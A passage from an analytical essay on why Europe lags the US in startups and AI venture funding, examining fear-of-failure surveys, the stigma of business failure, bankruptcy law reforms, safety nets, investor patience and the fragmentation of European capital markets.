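Among the 18 EU countries, those with higher fear rates tend to have lower startup rates (correlation −0.36). Without Romania, the correlation shrinks to about −0.18, which is too weak to mean much with only 17 countries. Canada has both a higher fear rate (48.0%) and a higher startup rate (25.4%) than the US.

Fear of failure and startup activity can also rise together over time. Global Entrepreneurship Monitor's *Entrepreneurship Fear of Failure on the Rise* (2025) reports that 44% of people surveyed worldwide in 2019 said fear of failure would stop them from starting a business, and that the share had risen by 2024. Yet startup activity reached record highs, according to Global Entrepreneurship Monitor's *GEM 2025/2026 Global Report* (2026). In the US, Kelley and colleagues found that 18% of adults were starting or running a new business in 2025,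 close to the record, while fear remained at the higher level it reached when the pandemic began. This pattern is plausible because people who take up a risky activity have more reason to think about the risk.

Fear of failure still seems to deter some Germans from starting businesses, even though Germans aren't noticeably more afraid of it than Americans. KfW (2025), the German state development bank, surveys tens of thousands of people by telephone about their plans to start businesses. In 2024, would-be founders who feared losing social status if they failed were 1.5 times as likely to give up as those who didn't. Those who worried about taking too much financial risk were 1.6 times as likely to give up, the same ratio as for people who had trouble getting finance. Part of the effect may come from weak business plans, which probably make people both worry more and give up more.

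### Older surveys, in which Americans were less afraid

The idea of the fearless American may come from older surveys. An undated article from years ago, Management-Issues' *Fear of failure discourages European entrepreneurs*, gives GEM figures of 21.2% for the US and 32.9% for the UK. The British rate was about 12 points higher than the American one then, and it was about 13 points higher in 2024. In the meantime the American rate roughly doubled. (The older figures may cover a different group of people, so the size of the rise is uncertain.)

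The same article cites a European Commission survey in which half of Europeans agreed that nobody should start a business that might fail. Any business might fail, so the statement, taken literally, opposes starting one at all. The survey is now old, and even when it was new it was poor evidence of whether Europeans give people who have failed a second chance. A cautious person might advise her son against opening a restaurant and still be glad to hire someone whose restaurant had closed.

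German attitudes have also changed quickly. In 2019, fear of failure would not have stopped 63% of Germans from starting a business, according to Global Entrepreneurship Monitor's *Key Findings from the 2019/2020 German National Report*. The other 37% either would have been stopped or gave no clear answer. Five years later, fear would have stopped 45% or 49%, depending on who is counted. What people call "culture" usually changes more slowly than this, so a pandemic, a jump in energy prices and a stagnant economy seem a likelier cause than a change in the national character.

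GEM also asks a panel of experts in each country whether its culture encourages people to start businesses. The American experts' average rating rose notably in 2024 and fell by 10% in 2025. American culture can hardly have changed that much in a year, so the experts were probably responding partly to the news.

### Are Americans more willing to take risks in general?

Fear of failure is only one measure of attitudes to risk. The Global Preferences Survey, by the economist Armin Falk and co-authors, combines how willing people say they are to take risks with their choices between sure and risky sums of money, such as €100 for certain or an even chance of €300 or nothing.

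This is a better test of temperament than GEM's question in one respect. Everyone faces the same imaginary stakes, so a German respondent does not have to consider German insolvency law. But it is further from the decision that matters here. Many people who would gamble €100 would not mortgage their house to start a company, and some founders who have done so dislike gambling.

The "uncertainty avoidance" index by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede is even less suitable. It is meant to measure people's discomfort with unclear or unpredictable situations, which is different from disliking risk. Roulette players, for example, take risks but know the exact odds, which founders usually don't. Critics also object that Hofstede built the original index from old surveys of a single company's employees. People who chose to work for a large company, and were hired by it, may not represent their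 country, and they are certainly an odd group to study to learn about founders.

GEM has other questions that bear on risk, and they put countries in different orders:

| Share of adults, 2024 | US | UK | France | Germany | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think they have the skills to start a business | 55.7% | 54.5% | 45.0% | 41.1% | 55.1% | 46.3% |
| Think it is easy to start one in their country | 57.2% | 58.6% | 48.8% | 32.9% | 21.9% | 78.4% |
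| Expect to start one within three years | 13.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 10.6% | 18.7% | 10.3% |
| Have put money into someone else's new business | 6.7% | 5.4% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 3.8% |

Italians are the most likely of the six to expect to start a business and the least likely to think it is easy. The question about expectations excludes people who already run a business, which removes many of the Americans keenest on running one. Even so, the Italian answers are a reason not to rely on what people say they will do.

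The last row is the most interesting because it records something people did. Americans were more likely than people in any of the 18 EU countries to have funded someone else's new business in the previous three years, although the Swiss were ahead, at 8.0%. This fits the view that Americans take more risks with new companies. But Americans also have higher incomes than most Europeans, and more friends and relatives with a new business to invest in.

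### Why these numbers cannot isolate culture

A person may fear failure because she has a lot to lose. An American who leaves a job to start a company may lose her employer's health insurance, while a German keeps her health cover but gives up the job protection she has built up over ten years. If a survey found them equally afraid, we still would not know whether they had the same temperament.

Americans and Europeans report similar levels of fear of business failure, which is puzzling if American bankruptcy law is more forgiving, as Bradford and others argue. Americans may have riskier businesses in mind when they answer surveys, or few people may know what bankruptcy law says until they need it. Americans could even be more timid by temperament, with their laws offsetting the difference. The survey data fit all three explanations about equally well.

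Researchers can get closer to an answer by comparing people who live under the same law. According to the German GEM findings for 2019, 11.8% of migrants in Germany were starting or running a new business, compared with 7.4% of German nationals. Both groups face the same insolvency law, so it cannot explain the difference. Culture may explain it, but so may other differences between the groups. Half of the migrants who had started a business did so because they lacked other work, and people who move abroad are probably bolder than average. A better test would compare migrants from different countries who live in the same city and have similar qualifications, because they would all have moved and face the same law.

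Germany's division was closer to an experiment, because East and West Germans had the same language and much the same history until the 1940s, and then lived under different systems for four decades. In 1989, between 10% and 12% of West German workers were self-employed. In the East, where the state had expropriated business owners in several waves, the rate was 1.8% by reunification. Institutions can therefore suppress enterprise almost completely, but a communist state is an extreme case and is weak evidence of how a longer wait for discharge from bankruptcy affects enterprise.

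Eastern and western Germany have had the same federal laws since 1990. Any difference in attitudes that persists can't come from today's law alone, but it could come from differences in savings, jobs and age as well as from habits people learned under the old system. Other regional comparisons have the same problem. Kelley and colleagues found that the Midwest was behind the rest of the US in startups, plans to start businesses and people's confidence in their own skills. Federal bankruptcy law applies in all four US regions, but the Midwest has different industries, and each state has its own rules on what property a bankrupt person can keep.

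In Germany, 15.2% of people aged 18 to 34 were starting or running a new business in 2024, compared with 7.3% of those aged 35 to 64, even though both groups live under the same national law. The younger group may have more modern attitudes, or they may just have fewer mortgages and children.

Comparing neighbours that share a language also holds some of the culture constant while the law varies. Austria and Germany have nearly the same fear rate, but the rate is about eight points lower in Switzerland, where most people also speak German. This suggests that something besides a shared German-speaking culture affects the rate, but Swiss wealth is as plausible an explanation as Swiss law.

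Venezuela shows that a supportive culture can achieve little by itself. In 2024, GEM's experts ranked its social and cultural norms 13th out of 56 countries, but its overall conditions for business 55th. Only 1.8% of its adults owned an established business, the lowest share in the survey.

### How much do averages say about AI founders?

Very few people in these surveys resemble the founder of an AI company. Of the Germans who were starting or running a new business in 2024, 64.5% expected to hire nobody in the next five years. Only 5% sold something new to the world, or about one in 200 German adults. In the US, the largest group of new businesses is in wholesale and retail, and about a third of new entrepreneurs run a franchise or sell franchises to others. Much of the American lead in startups therefore consists of shops and other ordinary businesses.

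A country can have enough founders willing to risk failure even if most of its people are not. Germany has roughly 50 million people aged 18 to 64. If one in a thousand were willing and able to found a technology company, that would be 50,000 people, far more than German venture investors could fund. The average German's fear of failure would matter only if it affected this small group too, for instance if their parents, partners or future employees talked them out of starting a company.

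Britain shows most clearly how misleading the average can be. Of the nationalities in the first table, the British fear business failure the most, well ahead of the French and Germans. Yet relative to GDP, British AI companies raised about five times as much venture capital in 2025 as those in the EU.

Tangen's remark that in Europe "you're dead" after going bust was about how other people treat a failed founder, whereas GEM's question measures how people feel before they start a business. A founder who isn't afraid of failure can still find that no bank will lend to her after a bankruptcy.

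## Does the treatment of failed founders change who starts companies and who gets funded?

The stigma of business failure can be self-sustaining even when it is a reasonable inference about founders. In *Essays on entrepreneurship, venture capital and innovation* (2002), the economist Augustin Landier modeled how this happens.

### How stigma can sustain itself

Founders in the model differ in ability, but their projects also depend on luck. Each founder learns privately how her project is going and can then continue, or abandon it and raise money for a new one. Investors can't tell whether she gave up because of bad luck or low ability, so they base their terms on the average ability of everyone who has given up.

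Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Of 100 founders, 50 are able and 50 are less able. Forty of the less able founders fail, and ten of the able ones fail through bad luck. Another 30 able founders have mediocre projects, each worth €1.2 million to its founder if she continues it. A new project costs €1 million and is worth €5 million if it succeeds, which happens 60% of the time for able founders and 20% of the time for less able ones.

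| | The 30 keep their mediocre projects | The 30 start again |
|---|---|---|
| Able people among those who gave up or failed | 10 of 50 | 40 of 80 |
| Average chance of success | 28% | 40% |
| What investors need from each success to break even | €3.6m | €2.5m |
| What an able founder can expect from starting again | €0.9m | €1.5m |
| What she gets from her mediocre project | €1.2m | €1.2m |

In the first case, able founders rarely give up a mediocre project, so investors would charge one who did too much for a new project, and she is right to keep the one she has. In the second case, she is right to start again, and investors are right to offer her better terms. Landier calls the first equilibrium conservative and the second experimental, and the same 100 people could end up in either.

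With these numbers, the tipping point comes when ten of the 30 start again. Investors then need €3 million from each success, and an able founder does equally well whether or not they start again. If more than ten start again, the rest gain by doing the same. A temporary push, such as a new bankruptcy law or a few famous comebacks, could therefore change a country's habits permanently.

*Start-up Financing* (Landier, 2003) presents a companion model in which founders choose how much risk to take. If most choose safe projects, able founders rarely fail, so employers treat failure as strong evidence of low ability and pay failed founders much less, which makes safe projects the better choice. If most choose risky projects, many able founders fail too, and failure reduces a founder's later pay only slightly.

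Landier measures stigma as the difference between what a founder earns after succeeding and after failing. Stigma hurts her even if she succeeds, because it weakens her position when she and the investor renegotiate halfway through a project. They split the gain from continuing, and whoever has the worse alternative gets less. In the model, an extra €100,000 of stigma moves €50,000 from the founder to the investor.

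High stigma also favours bank lending. A founder who dreads default will work hard to repay, so a bank can lend her a large sum at the start without understanding her technology. Where failure carries little stigma, she can threaten to walk away, so the investor needs technical expertise, control rights and the ability to pay in stages, which is roughly what venture capital provides. Landier suggests that this is one reason venture capital has been more common in the US than in Europe. If he is right, stigma partly explains Europe's shortage of venture capital.

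In the model, two societies of identical people can have different habits. This doesn't prove that Europe and the US are such a pair, since differences in law or market size could produce the same contrast. The experimental society also isn't always richer, because in the companion model the investors' expertise is expensive and worth paying for only if the risky projects are valuable enough.

### The French code for failed managers

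Until 2013, when a French court liquidated a company, the Banque de France, the central bank, put the code 040 on the manager's file for three years, even if there had been no fraud. Bankers saw the code on the first page they opened. In September 2013 the government abolished it for managers with only one liquidation, and more than 140,000 managers got a letter telling them so.

*Entrepreneurship and Information on Past Failures* (Cahn, Girotti and Landier, 2017) compared managers who had carried the code for the full three years with those who lost it after one or two. Losing it raised the chance of starting a new business in a given quarter by 0.15 percentage points, from a typical 0.67%, an increase of about a fifth. The 2021 journal version reports an increase of 19% or more. Some of these managers also ran companies that had not failed, and those companies borrowed more once the code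 was gone, especially in industries where a manager's talent matters most.

After the reform, a banker could still look up a manager's past liquidations for a few euros. Investors who reason as they do in Landier's first model would have paid for this information, and the reform would have changed very little. French stigma therefore seems to have come partly from how prominently the central bank displayed a failure, which a government can change quickly.

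The bankers had some reason for caution, though, because companies started by the returning managers were more likely to default. In the 2017 version, companies founded by managers who had carried the code were also less productive at first. The difference disappeared after six years, but that comparison covers only surviving companies large enough to be in the central bank's accounts database.

Other evidence on stigma is thinner. Simmons, Wiklund and Levie (2014), in *Stigma and business failure*, used data from the Global Entrepreneurship Monitor and found that people who had left a failed business were less likely to start another in countries with the most stigma and the most official marking of failure. These countries may also differ from others in how much funding is available to startups. Zunino et al. ran experiments on equity crowdfunding, in which many small investors buy shares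 online. Prospective investors considered a founder's past failure alongside signs of her skill, which is consistent with their drawing inferences from the failure and not just avoiding founders who had failed.

Bankruptcy carries a stigma in the United States too. *Life After Death*, a randomised trial with small US businesses, found that owners thought bankruptcy was embarrassing and a bad signal to employees and customers. Many assumed it always closes the business and had not heard of Chapter 11, which lets a company renegotiate its debts and keep operating. This may help explain why surveys find Americans about as afraid of business failure as most Europeans, even though US bankruptcy law is milder.

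### Does milder bankruptcy law create more founders?

Lenders often make the owner of a small company guarantee its debts personally, and her wait for discharge then matters a great deal.

Armour and Cumming (2008), in *Bankruptcy Law and Entrepreneurship*, studied 15 countries in Europe and North America from 1990 to 2005. They recorded how long a bankrupt person had to wait for discharge in each country and year. Where the law offered no discharge, they used the remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old, since a bankrupt person there could expect to keep paying until death. They tested whether self-employment rose within a country when its law became milder, allowing for economic growth, share prices, taxes and a few other factors.

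Cutting the wait for discharge from debts after bankruptcy by ten years went with a small rise in the self-employment rate, of about 1% (not one percentage point). Replacing Italy's law, which then offered no discharge, with the American one would have raised the rate by about 3.9%, an increase equal to roughly 0.2% of the population. By comparison, Americans are about twice as likely as people in the EU to be starting or running a new business.

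Minimum capital requirements were about as large a legal obstacle as bankruptcy law. Armour and Cumming found that lowering the minimum capital for a private company by €7,500, as France did, was associated with about as large an increase in self-employment as the introduction of debt discharge in Germany and the Netherlands.

A lenient bankruptcy law has two opposing effects on entrepreneurship. It insures founders against disaster, but it also makes lenders lend less because they expect to recover less. Studies of American states, which differ in how much of a bankrupt person's home they protect, have found both effects. One found that generous protection increased entrepreneurship overall. Another found that small increases in protection did more harm by reducing credit than good by insuring founders, while large increases did more good than harm.

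Self-employment is also a poor stand-in for startups, because it includes farmers and plumbers. Simple comparisons between countries change direction depending on whether they include Greece, Italy and Spain, where many people are self-employed for reasons that have little to do with bankruptcy, such as small family farms. Armour and Cumming reduce this problem by looking at changes within each country, but most of the people they count are still not founders of technology companies.

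### How long European founders now wait

The law has changed a lot since those data ended. The 2005 column below comes from Armour and Cumming.

| Country | Wait for discharge in 2005 | After later reforms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Immediate in law, usually a few months in practice | No major change for business debts |
| United Kingdom | 1 year | 1 year |
| Netherlands | 3 years | 18 months, since 2023 |
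| Germany | 6 years | 3 years, since a reform of 2020 |
| Italy | No discharge | 3 years at most, under a 2022 code |
| Spain | No discharge | Soon after liquidation, or after a payment plan of 3 to 5 years |

In France, creditors generally lose the right to pursue a business owner once the court closes the liquidation. There is no fixed wait, and closure can take anything from months to years. Spain's 2022 reform leaves many founders owing money to the state, because it limits how much tax and social security debt a court can cancel.

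Much of this change follows from a 2019 EU directive, which requires every member state to offer honest entrepreneurs a full discharge within three years, though countries may still make exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of Fear of Abuse in Consumer Bankruptcy* describes a similar loosening for consumers in Denmark, Austria, Poland, Slovakia and Romania, as lawmakers became less afraid that people would run up debts on purpose. A further EU reform, which negotiators agreed in November 2025, covers matters such as how administrators trace assets and how they can sell a failing business quickly. It may help creditors get their money back, but it does not shorten the time founders wait for a discharge.

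Tangen's "you're dead" therefore described Italian or Spanish law in 2005 much better than the law in 2024, when he said it. Courts, banks and neighbours may change more slowly than statutes. But if one applies Armour and Cumming's estimate to the present, cutting Germany's remaining three-year wait for discharge to zero would raise self-employment by only about 0.3%. That is probably too low, since the first three years after a failure must matter more to a founder than the last three of her life, but even an effect several times larger would be small.

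### Japan and the most promising founders

Even a small increase in the number of founders could matter if the extra founders were unusually good. Robert Eberhart, Chuck Eesley and Kathleen Eisenhardt examined this possibility in *Failure Is an Option*, a study of Japan over ten years. Before 2003, Japanese bankruptcy law punished managers and concentrated on recovering debts. A reform that year let executives keep their jobs and reorganise the company.

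Stanford Technology Ventures Program's *Spurring Successful Entrepreneurship by Bringing Down 'Failure Barriers'* reports that the rate at which "elite" founders, defined as people over 40 who had graduated from one of the country's top universities, started companies more than doubled after the reform. Companies founded a year after the reform grew 44% faster than companies of a similar age founded before it. Bankruptcies among elite founders also rose, as would be expected if the reform made people bolder.

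This is because such people have more to lose. A graduate with a senior job at a large company gives up a lot to start a business, and under the old law a failure could have ended her career. People with few prospects risk less, so a harsh law deters them less.

This is the most favourable result for critics of European bankruptcy law, but it comes from one country and one reform date. Japan's economy was recovering from a banking crisis at the time, and the recovery would also have helped new companies grow. In 2003 Japan also relaxed its minimum capital rules, so people could start a company with one yen. This change can hardly explain the surge in elite founders, who were the least likely to be short of capital, but it makes the total effect of the bankruptcy reform harder to estimate.

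### Safety nets that encouraged founders

If fear of losing everything keeps people from founding companies, a welfare state should make them more willing to do so. Two reforms allow a test of this, and in both cases more protection led to more founders.

In Canada, new mothers have the right to return to their old job after a period of leave. Most provinces extended this period from about 30 weeks to 52 for women who gave birth on or after 31 December 2000. In *Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?*, Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu (2016) used the census five years later to compare mothers whose first child was born within 60 days before or after the cutoff. Parents could not have planned for the cutoff, because the provinces announced the longer job protection in November 2000 at the earliest. Fathers of the same babies served as a control group, since they faced the same economy but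 few of them took leave.

The longer leave raised the share of mothers who were mainly self-employed by 1.9 percentage points, a large effect given that the average for all mothers in the sample was 4.2%. Many of the extra businesses were incorporated companies with employees. The women tended to start businesses in industries where setting up is cheap or failure is common, where a trial period is most useful. The effect was concentrated among women who had worked in industries where people who leave to start a business earn much less when they return.

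The same reform extended partial pay during leave from 25 weeks to 50. Gottlieb and colleagues found that longer pay alone had little effect, but they can't rule out that job protection works only when combined with some pay.

France changed its unemployment insurance at about the same time. Before then, an unemployed person who started a business lost her benefits, even if the business failed a month later. Under the new rules, she could keep her right to the remaining benefits for up to three years. If the business earned less than her benefits, the insurance made up the difference. *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (Hombert, Schoar and colleagues, 2020) compared industries where new firms are usually one-person businesses, the kind unemployed people start, with other industries. The number of new firms grew by 14 percentage points more in the quarter of industries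 where one-person businesses were most common among new firms than in the quarter where they were least common.

The subsidy does not seem to have attracted hopeless projects. The new firms were smaller at first, but they survived, hired and grew at much the same rates as earlier ones, and their founders were about as well educated. The jobs they created replaced jobs at small existing firms almost one for one. The shift still brought a gain, because recently created firms produced about €7,000 more per worker each year than the firms that shrank.

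For venture capital, the rare firm that becomes very large matters more than the average firm, but the evidence does not extend to such firms. In *Does Unemployment Insurance Change Selection into Entrepreneurship?*, the French team could not directly test whether the reform had made new firms more likely to become big.

These results count against the view that generous welfare states make people timid. They also count, slightly less strongly, against defences of the European model, because the French reform worked by removing a penalty that French rules had imposed on people who started a business. Europe has plenty of protection that people keep when they leave a job, which makes founding a company safer, but also plenty that they lose by resigning, such as severance rights, which makes founding one more expensive.

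A right to return to one's job is also not enough by itself. Gottlieb and colleagues note that Swedish workers can take up to six months' leave to try to start a business, but Swedes start businesses less than half as often as Americans.

### Should investors tolerate failure?

People who praise American investors for tolerating failure often mean that these investors will back a founder again after her company fails. Investors can also show tolerance by keeping a struggling company alive. These two kinds of tolerance can conflict, because an investor who closes companies quickly produces many failed founders, and in Landier's model stigma stays low partly because many failed founders are able.

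In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation* (2014), Xuan Tian and Tracy Yue Wang measured the patience of American venture firms by how long each had kept funding investments that eventually failed. Companies backed by more patient firms later produced more patents and more influential ones, and the difference was largest for companies with a high risk of failure. Younger venture firms were less patient, apparently because they had less money and had yet to build a reputation.

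The study compared only companies that had survived long enough to sell shares on the stock market. It therefore shows how investors' patience affected them, but leaves out the companies that patient investors turned down.

Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf have argued that those missing companies may be the most radical ones. Suppose that a project needs €1 million for a test and €9 million more to expand. If the test fails, spending the €9 million anyway brings back only €3 million, so a patient investor loses €6 million by carrying on. Compare a risky project that passes the test 10% of the time and then returns €80 million with a safe one that passes 80% of the time and returns €15 million:

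| Expected profit | Investor who stops after a failed test | Investor who always continues |
|---|---|---|
| Risky project | €6.1m | €0.7m |
| Safe project | €3.8m | €2.6m |

The investor who stops prefers the risky project, and the patient one prefers the safe project. Patience costs more on the risky project because there are more failures to be patient with. (The numbers are made up, but the logic is theirs.)

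Founders, however, usually like patient investors, particularly where failure would ruin them. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf show that investors competing for such founders may all promise patience, leaving nobody to fund the most radical ideas. They suggest this is more likely in parts of Europe and Japan. This pattern could also sustain itself, because stigma stays high when few investors close projects early.

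When testing an idea becomes cheaper, the case for stopping projects early gets stronger. According to Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, the riskiest projects then move to investors who fund many companies and drop most of them after the first round, while patient investors keep the more conservative projects. A European government that wants its public funds to back bolder companies might therefore do better to let those funds abandon projects sooner, although a minister would have to defend the resulting failures.

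In *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (2010), Paul Gompers and three colleagues compared the success rates of founders of American venture-backed companies by their track records, counting a company as a success if it went public. Founders who had succeeded before had a 30% chance of succeeding again, compared with 22% for those who had failed and 21% for first-time founders.

On these figures, an investor should treat a founder who has failed much like a first-time founder. There is little sign that founders learned from failure, contrary to a common claim in Silicon Valley, but also no reason to avoid them. However, the comparison includes only founders who raised venture capital again after failing, and investors had presumably turned down the worst of the others.

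The French managers who lost their code had higher default rates than other founders, while failed American founders did about as well as first-time founders. Landier's model would predict this difference if France were the more conservative country, because its failed founders would include fewer able people. But the French study covers small companies of all kinds and the American one only venture-backed companies, which could explain the difference just as well.

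### What this means for AI founders

None of these studies covers AI founders specifically. The Canadian and French reforms affected every kind of new business, and the American data on repeat founders predate the current AI boom. *Efficient Bankruptcy Bargaining Power and AI Innovation* did measure AI hiring, but only at existing firms. Any conclusion about AI startups therefore has to rest on how their founders differ from other people.

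Unlike many founders, an AI engineer can easily get a good job if her company fails. In *Entrepreneurial Risk Taking*, Choi (2018) found that young firms closed more often when their founders had better alternatives, but that the survivors grew faster, as one would expect if a good fallback leads people to take bigger risks. This suggests that AI engineers should be among the boldest founders in any country, and that stigma holds them back less than it does others. The Canadian result is consistent with this. Job-protected leave mostly helped women in industries that penalise people who leave and come back, and AI companies are unlikely to penalise a good engineer for having tried to start a company.

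Failure should also carry less stigma in AI because it depends so much on luck. For example, a startup can lose its market in a week when a large developer adds the same feature to its chatbot.

This argument has three problems. A well-paid job is also a reason not to found a company. An employer may hire somebody whom no investor would fund again, so the ease of finding a job doesn't prove that a European AI founder gets a second chance as a founder. And if the best jobs are at American laboratories, a failed founder in Paris may have to move to California to get one, and Europe would then also lose any company she starts next.

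Stigma probably matters more for people who want to bring AI into older industries. For example, a 48-year-old hospital manager in Milan with an idea for software that plans operating theatres knows the problem far better than a young engineer does. But her skills are worth much less outside hospitals, and her employer may not take her back if her startup fails. She has more in common with the elite Japanese founders than with an AI researcher. If harsh treatment of failure does hold back European AI startups, it probably does so by keeping people like her in their jobs.

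Personal bankruptcy matters little for frontier models, because no founder could use a house to guarantee a training run worth hundreds of millions of euros. A frontier developer also can't learn much from a €1 million test, so the case for stopping early is weaker, and it needs investors who can keep funding it through a disappointing year.

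## How much of the investment gap comes from finance and market size?

Between 2013 and 2023, venture investment averaged about 0.7% of GDP a year in the United States and 0.2% in the EU, according to *Stepping Up Venture Capital to Finance Innovation in Europe* (Arnold, Claveres and Frie, 2024), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. Relative to GDP, American startups of all kinds therefore raised about 3.5 times as much as those in the EU.

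For AI companies, the ratio was about eight in 2025. Dividing that by the general ratio of 3.5 leaves a factor of about 2.3 that is specific to AI. This factor is rough because the two ratios come from different years and databases, and OpenAI's $40 billion round accounts for some of it. The larger factor of 3.5 also applies to startups outside AI, so the AI Act can't explain it.

Brexit also widened the measured gap, because the EU's figures no longer include London, which was its largest venture capital centre. Counting British AI companies as European would cut the raw gap in 2025 from 12:1 to about 6:1.

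### Are European funds too small?

A venture fund that wants to put €50 million into each of 20 companies needs €1 billion. Few European funds are that large. Fratto, Gatti and colleagues (2024), in *The scale-up gap*, a study from the European Investment Bank, counted the funds opened between 2013 and 2023:

| Size of fund | US | EU | UK | US ÷ EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100m | 5,140 | 923 | 383 | 5.6 |
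| $100m to $249m | 1,112 | 297 | 129 | 3.7 |
| $250m to $499m | 510 | 79 | 56 | 6.5 |
| $500m to $999m | 269 | 25 | 26 | 10.8 |
| $1bn or more | 137 | 11 | 10 | 12.5 |

The bank's economists also followed companies that reached a valuation between $500 million and $10 billion. For the first five years, those in the EU and San Francisco raised similar amounts on average. By their tenth year, the EU companies had raised half as much. This held after the economists allowed for industry, founding year and the state of the economy. San Francisco is probably the best place in the world to raise venture capital, so the gap with the US as a whole might be smaller.

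Some of the same study's results fit badly with the natural explanation that European funds are too small. EU companies that reached the $500 million mark with an investor from outside the EU raised money no faster than those with an EU investor. If a shortage of European money were the main obstacle, the companies with access to American funds should have raised money faster.

European companies also become scarce long before they need a billion-dollar fund. The EU has about half as many venture-backed companies valued below $50 million as the US. It has only 15% as many valued between $50 million and $500 million, and 11% as many between $500 million and $10 billion. Most of the drop therefore comes at a size where ordinary funds can still pay. (Higher American valuations exaggerate this, because the same company might be worth $60 million in California and $40 million in Germany.)

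London has as many large funds as the whole EU, but foreign investors led 80% of the deals in which London companies reached $500 million, compared with 82% for EU companies and 14% for San Francisco companies. Dependence on foreign money evidently hasn't stopped Britain from doing much better than the EU.

### Pension funds, banks and governments

Large venture funds get much of their money from pension funds and insurers, which can wait ten years for a return. Arnold and colleagues put these institutions' assets at $42.5 trillion in the US and $11.9 trillion in the EU. Many EU countries rely mainly on pay-as-you-go pensions, which use today's workers' contributions to pay today's pensioners and so build up no large fund to invest. Europeans also keep more of their savings in the bank. In 2022, Americans invested $4.60 in shares, investment funds, pensions and insurance for every dollar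 that Europeans did, according to the IMF's *Europe Can Better Support Venture Capital to Boost Growth and Productivity* (2024).

European pension funds invest very little of their assets in startups. IO+'s *Pension funds set to drive Europe's innovation boom* (2025) puts the share at 0.12% of €3 trillion, or €3.6 billion. The news site Investment Officer compares a similar figure with more than 10% at American public funds, but the American figure probably covers all private equity, most of which buys established companies.

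Raising the European share to 1% would add about €26 billion. Spread over five years, that is roughly €5 billion a year for startups across all industries. It would help companies that need €50 million, but it would not pay for a frontier lab.

Some of the caution comes from financial regulation, which people rarely mean when they complain about European rules. EU law makes insurers hold a lot of capital against venture investments, and some countries cap what pension funds may put into them. The best evidence that such rules matter comes from the US, which let its pension funds invest in risky assets in 1979. Within eight years, pension funds' share of the money in venture funds rose from 15% to more than half.

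Large pension savings do not by themselves ensure that startups are well funded, however. In Sweden, a reform in the 1990s built up pension savings, and the funds became important venture investors, according to the Florence School of Banking and Finance's *Pay as you grow*. The Netherlands also has some of the largest pension funds in the world relative to its economy. Yet after ten years, successful startups in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had raised 60% less than those in San Francisco, while German startups had raised only 29% less, even though Germany's pensions are mostly pay-as-you-go. The samples are small, but they suggest that what pension managers invest in matters as much as how much money they manage.

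Banks can't easily fill the gap, even though EU banks hold assets worth about 300% of GDP, compared with 85% in the US. A startup's main assets are code and patents, which a bank would struggle to seize and sell, and supervisors make banks hold extra capital against risky loans.

Governments therefore provide more of the venture funding in Europe. The European Investment Fund, part of the European Investment Bank Group, provides 10% to 15% of the money that European venture funds raise and supports 40% to 50% of Europe's venture-backed startups in a typical year. Arnold and colleagues review studies of public venture funding and find that companies funded only by governments do worse than privately funded ones, perhaps because officials are worse at choosing companies or have other goals. Mixed public and private funding works better and generally brings in more private money.

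### Selling the company

Venture investors make their money when they sell their shares, either to another company or on the stock market. EU companies that grow large are bought or go public about as often as American ones. In the European Investment Bank's sample, 25% of the EU companies had listed on a stock exchange and 26% had been bought, compared with 20% and 26% of those in San Francisco.

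More than 60% of acquired EU companies went to foreign buyers, usually American, compared with 13% of those in San Francisco. Of the EU companies that listed, 38% chose an exchange outside Europe. Europe, including the UK, has 35 exchanges where companies can list, and the US has three. Splitting trade among so many exchanges makes shares harder to sell, so investors pay less for them.

The shortage of very large successes probably hurts venture funds' returns more than anything else about European exits, because one winner can pay for a whole portfolio. Only 2% of the EU companies later passed $10 billion, compared with 6% in San Francisco. For a fund, selling a company to an American buyer is as good as selling it to anyone else at the same price.

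The wider economy may lose something when the buyer is foreign, since a company that moves away no longer trains people or buys other startups locally. But a foreign sale can also fund new local companies. After the American company eBay bought Skype, Skype's Estonian engineers put their gains into new Estonian startups.

### Are investors cautious because returns were poor?

The median European venture fund has earned less than half as much a year as the median American one. These low returns suggest that Europe had fewer companies worth backing, or that its good companies could not grow as large. If Europe had lacked only money, the few investors there would have faced little competition for good companies and should have earned more than the Americans. On this reading of the returns, savers were right to be careful, and a government that pushes pension money into startups is putting people's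 retirement savings at risk.

The opposite view is that investors' caution lowers returns. A company that can't raise its next round has to sell early and cheaply, its investors do badly, and other investors stay away. Arnold and colleagues describe such a loop, in which weak exits discourage investment at every earlier stage.

Foreign investment is a partial test of whether a shortage of European finance explains the gap, because foreign investors can put their money anywhere. Over ten years, EU companies received 8.1% of the world's venture capital, while funds in the EU raised only 5% of it. So foreign investors found opportunities in the EU that European funds weren't financing. Most of the gap remained, though, even with American funds holding $924 billion to invest. This may be partly because venture investors prefer companies they can visit.

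Extra venture capital also tends to raise the price of investing in companies. Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner found in *Money Chasing Deals?* (2000) that when inflows to American venture funds doubled, the funds paid between 7% and 21% more for similar companies, which were no more likely to succeed. Europe starts with much less venture capital, so extra money might achieve more there. But on balance, Europe's low returns seem to be a reasonable cause of investors' caution as well as a result of it, and more capital will achieve little if the companies can't sell to a large market.

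### One market, 27 sets of rules

If the 20-person startup that sells software for screening job applicants is based in Lyon and wants customers in Munich, the GDPR and the AI Act are the same in both cities, but nearly everything else changes. To hire two salespeople in Munich, it has to register as a German employer, pay into German social insurance and learn German dismissal law. If it offers them stock options, Germany taxes these under its own rules. If it sets up the usual kind of German subsidiary, it needs a notary whenever the subsidiary's shares change hands.

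The startup then has to do most of this again in Poland, in another language. Entering each new country costs about the same whether the startup wins five customers there or 500, so the expense is hardest on small companies, and small countries may not be worth entering. An American competitor faces the same costs in Europe, but it arrives with revenue from a home market of 340 million people.

The EU has 24 official languages, which makes it harder to sell software across the bloc. AI has made translation very cheap, so this barrier has probably shrunk, but a Polish hospital will still want a Polish contract and someone to call when the software fails.

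Part of this fragmentation is regulatory, but most of the rules responsible are national. National governments set income taxes, most labour law and most company law, and they implement EU directives differently. Repealing EU rules would leave German notary requirements in place. Complaints about regulation and complaints about fragmentation are often about the same national rules, but the remedy for fragmentation is usually a new EU law.

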